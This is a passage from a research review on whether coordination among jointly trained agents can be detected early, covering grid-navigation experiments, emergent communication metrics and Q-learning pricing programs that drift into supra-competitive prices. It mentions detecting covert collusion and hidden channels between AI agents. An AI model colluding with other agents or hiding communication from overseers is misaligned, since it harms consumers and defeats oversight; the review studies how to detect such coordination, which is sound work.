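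The lead time might not carry over either. A network that groks can build its new method over thousands of steps because the training data stay the same. A rival that reacts to a half-formed strategy could disrupt it. The rival could also reinforce the strategy, as the matching agents did, and make the results change sooner.

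## Experiments with agents trained together

Researchers have trained many teams of agents, but most report little beyond the team's score. Experiments that also record a learning signal come closest to testing whether coordination can be detected early. Yamaguchi ran one of the largest of these and directly studied when coordination emerges and when it breaks down.

### Coordination on a crowded grid

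Yamaguchi's agents walk across a square grid towards a single goal. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. It loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 when it reaches the goal. The grids measured 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells on each side, and the agents filled between 3% and 50% of the cells. Yamaguchi left out the combination of size and density that needed the most computation, which left 19 combinations with teams of 2 to 288 agents. Each was trained for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds.

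Yamaguchi evaluates each combination by its success rate, which is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal, and by a stability index. The index is high when the temporal-difference error varies little, which Yamaguchi takes as a sign that the agents' changing policies hardly disturb one another.

Yamaguchi describes three regimes. On small, sparse grids, success and stability were high. On large or crowded grids, success fell to nearly zero and the agents jammed. In a fragile region between these, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. Yamaguchi draws two sharp boundaries around this region and compares the pattern to a phase transition.

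The maps of these regimes can't show a lead time, because they use only the last quarter of training. Each point describes the end state of a different combination, so going from sparse to crowded on the map doesn't follow a run through time.

The boundaries are also partly a product of the method. Yamaguchi sets the cut-offs for high success and high stability at the 60th percentile, so about eight of the 19 combinations count as high on each measure whatever the data. The fragile region contains the combinations within 0.4 of the point where the two cut-offs meet. If success and stability both fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the grid filled up, the map would still have two boundaries, one where both measures are about 0.88 and one where both are about 0.32, even though neither measure changed abruptly.

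Success would fall sharply in large teams even if the agents never affected one another, because the whole team fails if one agent doesn't reach the goal. If each agent independently reached the goal 95% of the time, a team of 2 would succeed in 90% of episodes, a team of 16 in 44%, and a team of 144 in fewer than one in a thousand. The rule for ending episodes may lower success further. An episode stops once the total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents. With 32 agents on the smallest grid, 29 arrivals within 20 steps are enough to end the episode, which would count as a failure if the test episodes stop in the same way.

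It is unclear whether stable learning indicates success or failure, because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about where it occurs. The main text says that learning is most stable on small, sparse grids and that error variance grows with density. The appendix says that error variance depends mainly on grid size and is larger on small grids. On large grids, it says, the variance is often low and flat, especially where the agents jam, which would mean that stable learning often accompanies failure.

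### What happened during training

Yamaguchi also plots two measures during training for six combinations: the spread of the agents' arrival times, which is small when they reach the goal at about the same moment, and the rate of joint arrival. These plots are the closest thing to a test of timing.

| Grid | Agents | Spread of arrival times | Joint arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 2 | Falls quickly | Becomes stable |
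| 16×16 | 16 | Falls quickly | Rises smoothly |
| 24×24 | 18 | Falls and recovers repeatedly | Rises and collapses repeatedly |
| 32×32 | 32 | Falls partly, with fluctuations | Partial |
| 16×16 | 128 | Agents struggle to synchronize | Fluctuates widely |
| 24×24 | 144 | Stays large | Stays low |

The two measures change together, and Yamaguchi doesn't report that either one moves first. Across all 19 combinations, joint arrival was frequent only where the spread was small, and Yamaguchi concludes that coordination requires synchronization. But much of this link is arithmetic, because if the whole team arrives within 20 steps, no two arrival times can differ by more than 20. The agents get no extra reward for arriving together, so a small spread may just mean they have all learned to get there quickly. Synchronized arrival is too closely tied to joint arrival to serve as an early signal of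 it.

Error variance is a better candidate because it comes from the learning process. On the 24×24 grid with 36 agents, it grew throughout training, and the variance of the gradients (which set the size of the weight updates) began to rise later. With 18 agents, error variance stayed high while coordination came and went. The exploration rate reaches its minimum after about 230 episodes, so its decline can't explain these later changes.

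But lasting coordination did not follow in either case. Growing error variance might therefore be a useful warning that coordination is failing, but that is different from detecting when coordination begins. Yamaguchi writes that this growth "predicts the onset of fragile and jammed regimes", but doesn't use it to forecast any run. The error curves in the full set are also averages over 50 runs, which can hide a sudden change in any single run.

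The individual runs could support a much better test. If some runs of a fragile combination settled into coordination and others did not, the runs would provide both successes and controls with identical settings. One could choose an alarm threshold using 25 of the runs and test it on the other 25.

### One network, many agents

A single network controls all the agents and learns from their pooled experience, although Yamaguchi calls them independent. Each update changes every agent's policy at once, so the policies would move together even if no agent responded to another. Rival sellers would not normally share a network.

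The network can still treat the agents differently because each agent's input includes an identifier. Yamaguchi removed the identifiers in a further experiment, with 25 runs per combination on the two smaller grids. Without them, success and stability hardly varied with density, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the disturbances that produce the regimes.

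A simpler explanation may be that identifiers give the network more to learn as teams grow. Each identifier is a list with one entry per agent, so on these grids it adds between 2 and 128 inputs to the network. Removing the identifiers removes this added difficulty along with the differences between agents. Yamaguchi also overlooks that identical agents still disturb one another when their shared policy changes. Error variance stayed low without identifiers even though the agents didn't coordinate, which is another reason not to treat low variance as a sign of coordination.

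Sharing a network can also change whether agents cooperate. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. When all the agents shared one network, cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. The collapse was less severe when the agents were split at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Giving the network information about how far training had progressed and how much the agents were exploring also made the collapse less severe.

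In the runs where cooperation collapsed, the network's value estimates for cooperating and defecting were also closer together. An observer could track this gap during training, but Weng and Lee compare it across conditions and don't show whether it shrinks before cooperation falls.

### Does policy entropy fall first?

Policy entropy is the signal that researchers log most often. Kamthan (2025), in *Learning to Lead Themselves*, tracked it while three agents learned to cover three landmarks, one each, without communicating. This task requires a division of labour. Kamthan trained the agents with five random seeds, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

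Over 50 epochs, entropy fell from 2.28 bits, near the maximum of 2.32 for five actions, to 0.59 bits. (Kamthan gives 1.58 and 0.406, evidently in natural-log units.) The success rate rose from 45% to 85% within the first 25 episodes and then levelled off. Distinct roles appeared from about epoch 30. If an epoch is one episode, most of the improvement came before the roles were clear and while entropy was still falling, so low entropy came with or after success.

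Even this order is uncertain, because Kamthan doesn't explain how epochs relate to episodes. The timeline is also very different in a longer run of 1,500 episodes, where the agents acted almost randomly for the first 200 episodes and improved mainly between episodes 200 and 500. The initial success rate of 45% is hard to believe, because success requires a different agent within 0.1 units of each landmark in an area two units wide, and untrained agents should rarely manage that.

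In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated aerial robots and one ground robot to find three targets, using four different reward schemes. Entropy fell quickly under the three schemes that worked. Under the fourth, which rewarded the robots only for getting closer to a target, entropy stayed high and the robots hardly learned anything.

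Entropy thus distinguished success from failure, but so did the reward curves, and Calzolari and colleagues don't compare the timing of the two. The failed team is also the wrong control for detecting coordination, because it had not learned the basic task. A robot can reach a target alone, so entropy would fall as each robot became more skilled, with or without teamwork. A better control would be a team of skilled robots that ignore one another.

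Entropy doesn't always fall as agents organise themselves. *Experience as a Compass* (2026) describes a system that learns how to divide work among several agents, and tracks how unpredictable the next agent in the chain is. This entropy rose at first, then settled at an intermediate level, which the paper interprets as structured but still flexible cooperation. A detector triggered only by a steep fall in entropy would have missed this change.

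### What the training settings add to the curve

Policy entropy depends on the training settings as well as on what the agents have learned. Suppose an agent using Boltzmann exploration values one of two actions 0.2 higher than the other. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time, and its policy has an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the schedule lowers the temperature to 0.1, the agent takes that action 88% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits, although the agent has learned nothing new.

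PPO usually works without an explicit temperature, but it often adds a bonus for entropy to the objective:

objective = reward term + β × entropy.

In a one-step choice, the best policy under this objective is the Boltzmann policy with temperature β (if entropy is in natural-log units). The bonus therefore keeps the policy partly random even after learning has finished. Kamthan used a constant β of 0.01 and found that a higher value made coverage unstable and a lower one made the agents explore too little. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on this policy as halving β.

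A large enough bonus can prevent a convention from forming. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves this for agents that learn by an idealised form of policy gradient. With a sufficiently high β, they always converge to the same joint policy, which treats equivalent options equally. In the matching game, agents with β above 0.5 would keep choosing between A and B with equal probability instead of settling on one. Every run would show high entropy and no coordination because of the β that the engineer chose.

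More randomness can also have opposite effects across experiments. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) varied only the entropy bonus, β, in a game where agents contribute to a common pot. When contributions earned little, a β above 0.01 helped cooperation emerge because the agents tried cooperating more often early on. When contributions earned more, a high β slowed the approach to full cooperation. In Weng and Lee's experiment, more exploration caused cooperation to collapse. High entropy early in training can therefore be a good or bad sign depending on the system, so an alarm threshold tuned on one of these systems would be misleading on the other.

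At a minimum, researchers should plot the temperature or entropy bonus next to the policy entropy. Training control agents with the same schedule but no opportunity to coordinate would show how much of the fall in policy entropy is unrelated to coordination.

### Equal scores with different coordination

Another approach is to count how often coordination succeeds or fails. Cardei and colleagues did this in a task where agents choose jobs at different locations. If several agents choose the same job, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. The researchers counted these conflicts and lost turns after training, with learning switched off, and averaged the counts over five random seeds.

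Across 276 comparisons between pairs of training methods in the same setting, the average scores differed by at most 1% in 121. But in 38 of these 121, one method lost at least twice as many turns as the other, and in 31, one method had at least twice as many conflicts. Some of these gaps may be noise, since each average comes from only five runs, and a large ratio can reflect a small absolute difference. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in lost turns, conflicts, or both.

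Cardei and colleagues also changed coordination deliberately, by penalising agents for losing a conflict during training. Conflicts fell by 22%, 12% and 4% for the three methods they tested, while the task score changed by less than 0.4%. Coordination can therefore improve with almost no change in the score. In such a case there is no lead time to calculate, and an observer who treats the score as the only proof of coordination would count a correct alarm as false.

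A low conflict count doesn't always indicate coordination. In a simulated warehouse, four robots trained by one method avoided conflicts mainly by doing very little. They hardly ever blocked each other, with 0.16% of movements cancelled, but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Robots trained by another method had 2.3% of their movements cancelled and made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

Measures of dependence between agents can miss a division of labour. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers to catch a faster opponent and measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action. It reached 0.375 bits for pursuers that could see one another, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the other strategies. In one of those other teams, the pursuers couldn't see their teammates but coordinated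 through fixed roles they had learned, such as always approaching from the left, and they had little influence on each other during the chase.

The mutual information also rose slightly for pursuers that ran straight at the opponent and ignored their teammates, which Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination". Among the pursuers that could see each other, influence increased as they became slower relative to the opponent. The researchers measured this after training, and slower pursuers also face a harder task, so the increase does not necessarily mean that influence grew as training moved through the same speeds, from fast to slow.

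### Signals followed through training

As of December 2026, no one appears to have fixed an alarm rule in advance and tested it on new training runs of agents trained together, some with coordination and some without. A few experiments track how strongly agents respond to each other as they learn. The most detailed is still the simulated soccer experiment by Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*.

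A population of 32 players trained in two-against-two matches, with random teammates and opponents each time. The players moved randomly at first, then learned to chase the ball, with both teammates crowding around it. Later they spread out and made more long passes. The overall frequency of passes stayed about the same throughout, so counting passes would not have revealed the change.

Liu and colleagues measured how much a player's actions depended on part of what it saw, such as its teammate's position, by replacing that part with ten alternatives and calculating how much the player's action probabilities changed. The ball's position mattered early on. The influence of the other players levelled off at first, then began to grow again at about 5 billion training steps. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, a teammate's position came to matter more than that of either opponent.

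They also tested saved copies of a player in a fixed situation, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. The copy saved at 5 billion steps made 0 successful passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. The copy saved at 80 billion steps made 76 and 56, respectively.

This looks like an early signal, because the player already responded more to its teammate while it still rarely passed. But the response began to grow as the players spread out and chased the ball less, so it accompanied a visible change in behaviour. Two saved copies are too few to show when passing in the test situation began to improve. The players were also responding more to their opponents, so not all of the growing dependence was teamwork.

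Policy entropy would have been hard to interpret here. Weaker players regularly copied the network weights and training settings of stronger ones, with small random changes, and this gradually lowered the coefficient on the entropy bonus. Any fall in entropy would therefore partly reflect the lower coefficient.

Experiments on flocking could provide a simpler test. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025) records the agents' average distance from the centre of the group and the average agreement between their directions of movement in each training episode, but it doesn't compare when the two begin to change. If the agents' directions began to agree before the group held together, alignment would be a leading signal of cohesion, at least in this task. Testing this would require the curves from individual runs, including some in which no flock forms.

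## Experiments on communication learned from scratch

A soccer player's move changes both the game and what its teammate sees, so it is hard to separate influence on the teammate from ordinary play. Influence is easier to study through messages that do nothing except reach another agent. Agents can develop a code for such messages during training, which researchers call emergent communication.

### A game that starts in deadlock

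The standard setup is the sender-receiver game, in which one agent must identify an object from the other's message. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) explains that the messages mean nothing at the start. When the receiver happens to choose correctly, the reward makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did, and a symbol can gradually come to stand for an object.

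Communication is hard to start because signalling and listening are each useless without the other. Slightly regular messages often fail to break this deadlock, even though they give the receiver something to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If one choice is clearly best without any message, a receiver should ignore messages that are close to random.

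Suppose the object is A 70% of the time and B 30%. A receiver that always picks A is right 70% of the time. Now the sender begins to favour symbol X for A and Y for B, using the matching symbol with probability q. After a Y, B is the better guess only if 0.3q is greater than 0.7(1 − q), which means q has to exceed 0.7. Until then the best receiver still always picks A, and the reward gives the sender no reason to go on. At q = 0.7 the messages already carry 0.10 bits about the object, so someone measuring them would have an early signal. But the sender would have to get that far by luck, and an entropy bonus would pull q back towards 0.5. (If A and B were equally common, there would be no such threshold.)

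The deadlock is still a problem for current methods. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained two simulated robot arms to move a shared bar to a target that only one of them could see. With a hand-written code of four symbols, the arms succeeded 94% of the time. When they had to learn a four-symbol code themselves, they succeeded 56% of the time, not significantly better than the 49% they achieved without communicating. Starting with a receiver that had already learned the hand-written code raised success to 86%. Four symbols were therefore enough, and the agents failed mostly because they did not discover a code.

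### Measuring signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, and positive listening means that messages change the receiving agent's behaviour.

They compare several measures, three of which are forms of mutual information. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. If a seller sends X before charging a high price and Y before charging a low one, its speaker consistency is high, whether or not its rival reads the messages. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action. It is meant to detect listening, but pooling all situations can hide a response.

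The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids this with the kind of intervention that Jaques and colleagues used for actions. In one fixed situation, the observer feeds the receiver each possible message m in turn and reads its action probabilities, p(a | m). The influence in that situation is

Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where the sum runs over messages and actions, p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m, and p(a) is the receiver's average probability of action a. CIC is the average over many situations.

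For example, suppose the sender uses X and Y equally often. In one situation the receiver chooses A 90% of the time after X and 10% after Y, and in another, equally common situation it does the reverse. Instantaneous coordination is zero because, averaged over both situations, the receiver chooses A half the time after either symbol. CIC is 0.53 bits because the message affects the receiver's choice within each situation.

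*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can coordinate without having similar codes, so measuring code similarity could miss coordination. In the paper's game, agents take turns as sender and receiver, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Two agents may use the same symbol for different states and still communicate perfectly in both directions, if each has learned how to react to the other's usage. The mismatch became a problem only when a new partner joined. Guaranteeing a shared code required at least three agents that could all interact with one another.

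### Messages that nobody reads

Lowe and colleagues show that agents can appear to communicate when they aren't communicating. Their two agents played games defined by payoff tables, with 2, 4 or 8 actions each and 4, 6 or 10 possible messages. In each round, one agent sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. Both could see the whole payoff table, and their interests only partly overlapped.

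Each agent was a small neural network with two layers that fed separate outputs for actions and messages. The agents trained for 250,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded choices more likely, with a small entropy bonus added. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents developed no signalling. They settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions.

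When Lowe and colleagues drew new payoffs at random in every round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action. Speaker consistency reached 0.19 in the smallest game and 0.54 in the largest (in natural-log units), compared with 0.02 or less for random messages. The messages also had lower entropy than random ones. In one example, an agent clearly announced its next action in its messages.

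But the other agent was hardly listening. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had practically no effect on its action probabilities. (The published CIC scores look high, at 1.4 to 2.3, but this is because their minimum is the logarithm of the number of messages, not zero. The averages exceed that minimum by at most 0.022.)

To check this, they trained new agents while replacing every message with random symbols before delivery. No information could get through, but each agent's original messages still predicted its own actions just as well, and the agents earned about the same reward.

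| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show where the correlation came from. To choose well, a network has to sort situations by the action they call for. The message output is computed from the same layer that does this sorting, so even with random, untrained weights it tends to give different messages before different actions. When a separate network produced the messages, the correlation nearly disappeared.

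Detection based on correlation would have raised a false alarm here. Speaker consistency rose because each agent was learning to act, and no communication followed. Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern when agents remembered the previous five rounds. They suspect this failure can occur whenever actions and messages share layers, which is a frequent design, but they don't claim that the failure is common.

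The agents also had little reason to listen to each other. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action, and its accuracy barely fell when they left out that agent's message, because the payoff table already provided most of the same information.

Researchers have started to apply these distinctions to newer systems. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening and causal influence to language models that exchange internal states instead of text. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) measures listening to look for private conventions.

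### Which way message entropy moves

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found a more complicated pattern than a simple fall in entropy as random symbols turn into a code. Their sender saw a random 8-bit number. The receiver saw some of those bits and had to work out the rest from a single symbol, which the sender chose from 1,024, enough to encode 10 bits.

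In successful runs, the messages carried little more than the information the receiver lacked. When the receiver lacked 3 bits, for instance, message entropy ended up near 3 bits, although the sender saw all 8 and could have sent them. The same held when agents had to sort images into classes, with the number of classes ranging from 2 to 100.

Entropy generally fell if it began above the minimum the task required, and rose if it began below. Kharitonov and colleagues also compared one successful and one failed run for each version of the task. The failed run had higher entropy than the successful one in some versions and lower in others, and they concluded that entropy has no systematic relation to success.

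A small example shows why. Suppose a sender has four symbols for two equally common objects.

| Sender's behaviour | Entropy of all messages | Entropy once the object is known | Information about the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Always the same symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One symbol per object | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two interchangeable symbols per object | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

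Message entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 when a sender starts with random symbols and ends with one symbol per object, but rises from 0 to 1 when the sender starts by repeating a single symbol. If the code has synonyms, overall entropy may not change. The information a message carries about the object is its overall entropy minus its entropy given the object, so plotting only one of them can mislead. Even the difference shows only that the sender is signalling, not that the receiver uses the messages. When the receiver in Kharitonov and colleagues' game could see the whole number, the messages still carried considerable information, but shuffling them made almost no difference to the receiver's accuracy.

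In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026), two agents had to meet at a treasure on a 5×5 grid and could send each other one of four symbols at each step. Zhang reports that symbol entropy rose during training and levelled off at 2.6 bits. This rise is compatible with Kharitonov and colleagues' result, provided that the agents started with too few distinct messages for the task.

But the reported figure can't be right for a single symbol, because four symbols allow at most 2 bits. Zhang also says that two symbols made up 77% of the messages, which limits the entropy to about 1.8 bits. It also isn't clear that the agents needed to communicate, since each could see the treasure, walk there and wait. This takes at most eight steps from a corner, but the trained agents took 29 on average. Kharitonov and colleagues' training curves are much better evidence that entropy can rise as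 a code develops.

### When a signal is worth sending

The value of a message depends on what the receiver already knows. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested this with two simulated robots looking for a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could switch a signal on or off, and its partner could sense the signal's direction. An evolutionary algorithm selected and mutated the robots' networks over 150 generations, rewarding only the share of time the robots spent on the food. The networks did not learn during the robots' lifetimes.

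Three runs reached almost the same score in different ways. In the first, the robots signalled when they were on the food. In the second, they never signalled. In the third, they signalled almost constantly while searching and occasionally interrupted the signal when on the food, so that it worked as a beacon. In another run, the robots had a compass pointing to the food.

| Run | Signals on food / elsewhere | Normal score | Signal blocked | Direction randomised |
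|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% / 1% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0% / 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 83% / 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| With compass | 0% / 0% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Unlike the score alone, the two interventions show which networks were using the signal. In run 3, blocking the signal exaggerates its importance, because a network that has always received a signal may malfunction without one. Randomising the direction is a fairer test in that run, and it still cut the score by two thirds.

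With the compass, the population's average score reached 0.9 within 40 generations, but signalling took until generation 65 to fall below 1.5% and stopped by generation 90. Signalling therefore kept declining well after the robots had mastered the task. Montes-Gonzalez doesn't compare the timing of signals and scores in the runs where communication emerged.

Communication was no more common in a larger arena, where two of three runs again developed a signal. But the larger arena did separate the strategies' scores, which were 0.55 for signalling on the food, 0.39 for silence and 0.23 for the beacon, so communicating can be worse than staying silent. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each strategy appears, and the compass result comes from a single run.

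### Does signalling come first?

Eccles and colleagues come closest to an answer. They followed both the speaker and the listener during training. Each saw a different handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener can be right only 10% of the time.

Eccles and colleagues froze the agents at intervals. To measure how informative the speaker was, they calculated how much reward a perfect listener could gain from the frozen speaker's messages. To measure how responsive the listener was, they calculated how much reward a perfect speaker could gain with the frozen listener.

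With ordinary training, neither gain rose, and none of the 50 runs developed useful communication. When the speaker received a training bonus for sending different messages in different situations, it became informative first, the listener became responsive later, and 98% of runs succeeded. When the listener instead received a bonus for reacting to messages, the order reversed, and 88% succeeded. The side that received the bonus changed first, so signalling has no fixed place in the sequence.

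These potential gains are attractive as early signals because neither can cross a given threshold later than the reward does. The agents can't beat the best possible score without communication by more than a perfect listener could gain from the current messages, or by more than a perfect speaker could gain with the current listener. The gains might not cross the threshold any earlier than the reward, though, and Eccles and colleagues don't report the lead time. The listener's potential gain would probably also have avoided the false alarm in Lowe and colleagues' games, where the messages added almost nothing to what the payoff table revealed. However, calculating it requires knowing the right answers, which an observer of two pricing programs would not have.

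In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), a speaker that could see a whole map guided a listener to a flag in one of two corridors. The spread of the listener's weights on incoming messages widened as success rose above the 50% possible without communication. Listening therefore looks like a coincident signal, but Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky didn't measure a lead time. Weights are also weak evidence of listening, since Lowe and colleagues found that agents that ignored messages still had weights on them about as large as their weights on the payoffs.

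As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that times signalling, listening and reward in individual runs and checks for false alarms in runs where no code emerges. A second experiment by Eccles and colleagues would suit such a test. One agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, while its partner could reach it but not easily find it. Without any bonus, 14 of 50 runs (28%) developed useful communication, leaving 36 controls with identical settings. Saved copies of the agents from these runs would show whether the speaker became informative before the reward rose, and how often it became informative in runs where the listener never responded.

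## Simulated pricing algorithms before prices rise

Two pricing programs exchange no messages, so an early sign of coordination has to come from their prices, policies or value estimates. In a simulated market, researchers can record all three from the first period, and they know exactly what the competitive price would be.

### The standard experiment

Most of this research follows the Q-learning experiment that Calvano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms with equal costs sell similar products, and the firm that charges more loses some, but not all, of its customers. Each firm's pricing program stores only the last pair of prices, and its rate of exploration falls on a preset schedule.

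Researchers compare the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price (a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm has no costs and sells 1 − (its own price) + ½ × (its rival's price). The competitive price is then 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. The usual index of collusion is

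Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If both firms charge 0.80, the price is 40% of the way between the benchmarks, but the profit measure Δ is already 0.64. Any lead time therefore depends on whether the outcome measure is price or profit.

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then gradually rose. The researchers considered the programs settled once the price that either program would choose in any given situation had not changed for 100,000 periods, which took about a million periods. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program retaliated by cutting its own price.

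This test matters because high prices can have another cause. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) explains that Calvano and colleagues later called collusion genuine if reward and punishment sustain the high price, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Frick reports that programs trained with PPO, the method that limits each change of policy, reached a Δ above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods without punishing undercutting, because they charged high prices whatever the rival did.

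### Forced price cuts during training

If punishment developed before prices rose, a forced price cut could be an early test. Frick comes closest to trying this. At five points in training, Frick froze both programs, let them play for 50 periods, and then forced one of them to spend one period charging its most profitable response to the rival's last price. Frick compared that program's profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut.

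After 10,000 periods, with prices still close to the competitive level, the price cut was unprofitable in 41% of cases. The share was 29% after 30,000 periods and 36% after 50,000, when some pairs had learned to keep prices high. The share therefore gave no warning of the price rise. The early figure is probably weak evidence of punishment, because at competitive prices the most profitable response is almost the same as the current price. The test then compares two nearly identical histories, and tiny differences decide the result.

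A better early test might be to start frozen copies of the programs at high prices and check whether prices stay high. At the end of one of Frick's runs, the two programs had two stable price levels, one near the competitive price and one far above it. They returned to the high level after a small price cut but fell to the low level after a large one. Such a pair could charge competitive prices even after learning to sustain high ones. Frick mapped these responses only at the end of training, so it is unclear whether the high level appears before prices rise.

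### Coupled value estimates

Programs without memory can't punish, but their prices can still rise together. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how. In its simplest market, two sellers charge either 0.5 or 2. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and sellers with equal prices share them. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A seller who undercuts alone earns 1.25 and leaves the other with nothing, so each seller earns more at the low price whatever the other charges.

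When both programs charge the high price, their occasional experiments with the low price earn 1.25, so their estimates of its value gradually rise. Eventually one program switches to the low price. The other then earns nothing at the high price and soon switches too. Both now earn only 0.625, and because they charge the low price nearly every period, their estimates of its value drop quickly. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates of its value still mostly reflect the time when both charged it. The high price soon has the higher estimated value again, both programs return to it at about the same time, and the profit of 1 confirms the estimate.

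Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two programs' estimates spontaneous coupling. They derive its limits in a similar game, where two agents each keep $2 or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g and the agents split it equally. For agents that start with identical estimates, coupling can sustain cooperation only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With g = 1.8, this is 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. At 10% exploration, their formula implies that the agents prefer to cooperate about 99% of the time.

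Banchio and Mantegazza don't measure a lead time, but the pricing example shows how one could arise. Suppose both programs rate the low price at 1.2 and the high price at 0.9, have a learning rate of 0.05, don't explore and give no weight to future profits. Both charge the low price and earn 0.625 each period, so their estimates of its value fall. After 15 periods, those estimates drop below 0.9 and both programs switch to the high price. During those periods, someone reading the value tables could see the gap between the low-price and high-price estimates narrowing while prices stayed the same. With a learning rate of 0.005, the warning would last about 150 periods.

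The shrinking gap within each table provides the warning, but a useful alarm would require both gaps to close at nearly the same time. If the second program rated the high price at only 0.8, the first would switch alone after 15 periods and earn nothing. Its estimate for the high price would fall to 0.855, and it would immediately return to the low price. An alarm based on the first program's table alone would have been false. A correlation between the two tables is weaker evidence, since a shared exploration schedule can also produce it.

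An engineer can also spot the risk before training starts. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a program learns about every action at the same speed, coupling can't keep it away from an action that is always best. Such a program would have to calculate what every price would have earned in each period, which an ordinary Q-learner doesn't do. While both sellers charged 0.5, each program would then learn that charging 2 earns nothing against a cheaper rival.

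### Correlated prices from independent experiments

Many firms use a much simpler method than Q-learning. They estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, then charge the most profitable price on that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this can raise prices even if each firm experiments independently.

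The estimated curve leaves out the rival's price. If the two firms' prices have tended to rise together, each firm has lost few customers when it raised its price, because its rival was usually raising its price too. Each firm therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. In the market with benchmarks of 0.67 and 1, the effect is as follows, provided that both firms' past prices have the same average and spread.

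| Correlation of past prices | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Price at which the firms settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 (competitive) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 (monopoly) |

The firms begin by charging uncorrelated random prices. If both average 0.50, each calculates a best price of 0.625 when they stop experimenting, so both raise their prices at once. This makes their price histories correlated, which flattens both estimated demand curves and pushes prices up further. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation never disappears if both firms start far enough above the competitive price, or both far enough below it. If the random prices varied very little, firms that start below the competitive price eventually approach the monopoly price.

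The correlation gives no early warning when firms start above the competitive price. If they start below it, the correlation becomes positive before prices exceed that level, but the interval can be very short. With an average starting price of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, Baek and colleagues' averaged equations imply that prices pass the competitive level after about 3% of the experimental phase.

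After 100 periods of experiments, the lead is three periods. The correlation is about 0.2, only two standard errors above zero, so an observer could hardly have detected it in time. The signal can work only after a long experimental phase. After 10,000 periods of experiments, the wait is about 300 periods, and the correlation would exceed three standard errors about 250 periods before prices passed the competitive level.

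Most of the correlation would also count as spurious under the standard correction for drift, the block shuffling that Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend, because it exists only where both firms' prices move in the same direction over time, like those of the drifting pair of sellers. But here the drift itself raises prices, because the firms' own regressions pool the whole history. An observer would have to calculate the correlation the same way the firms do.

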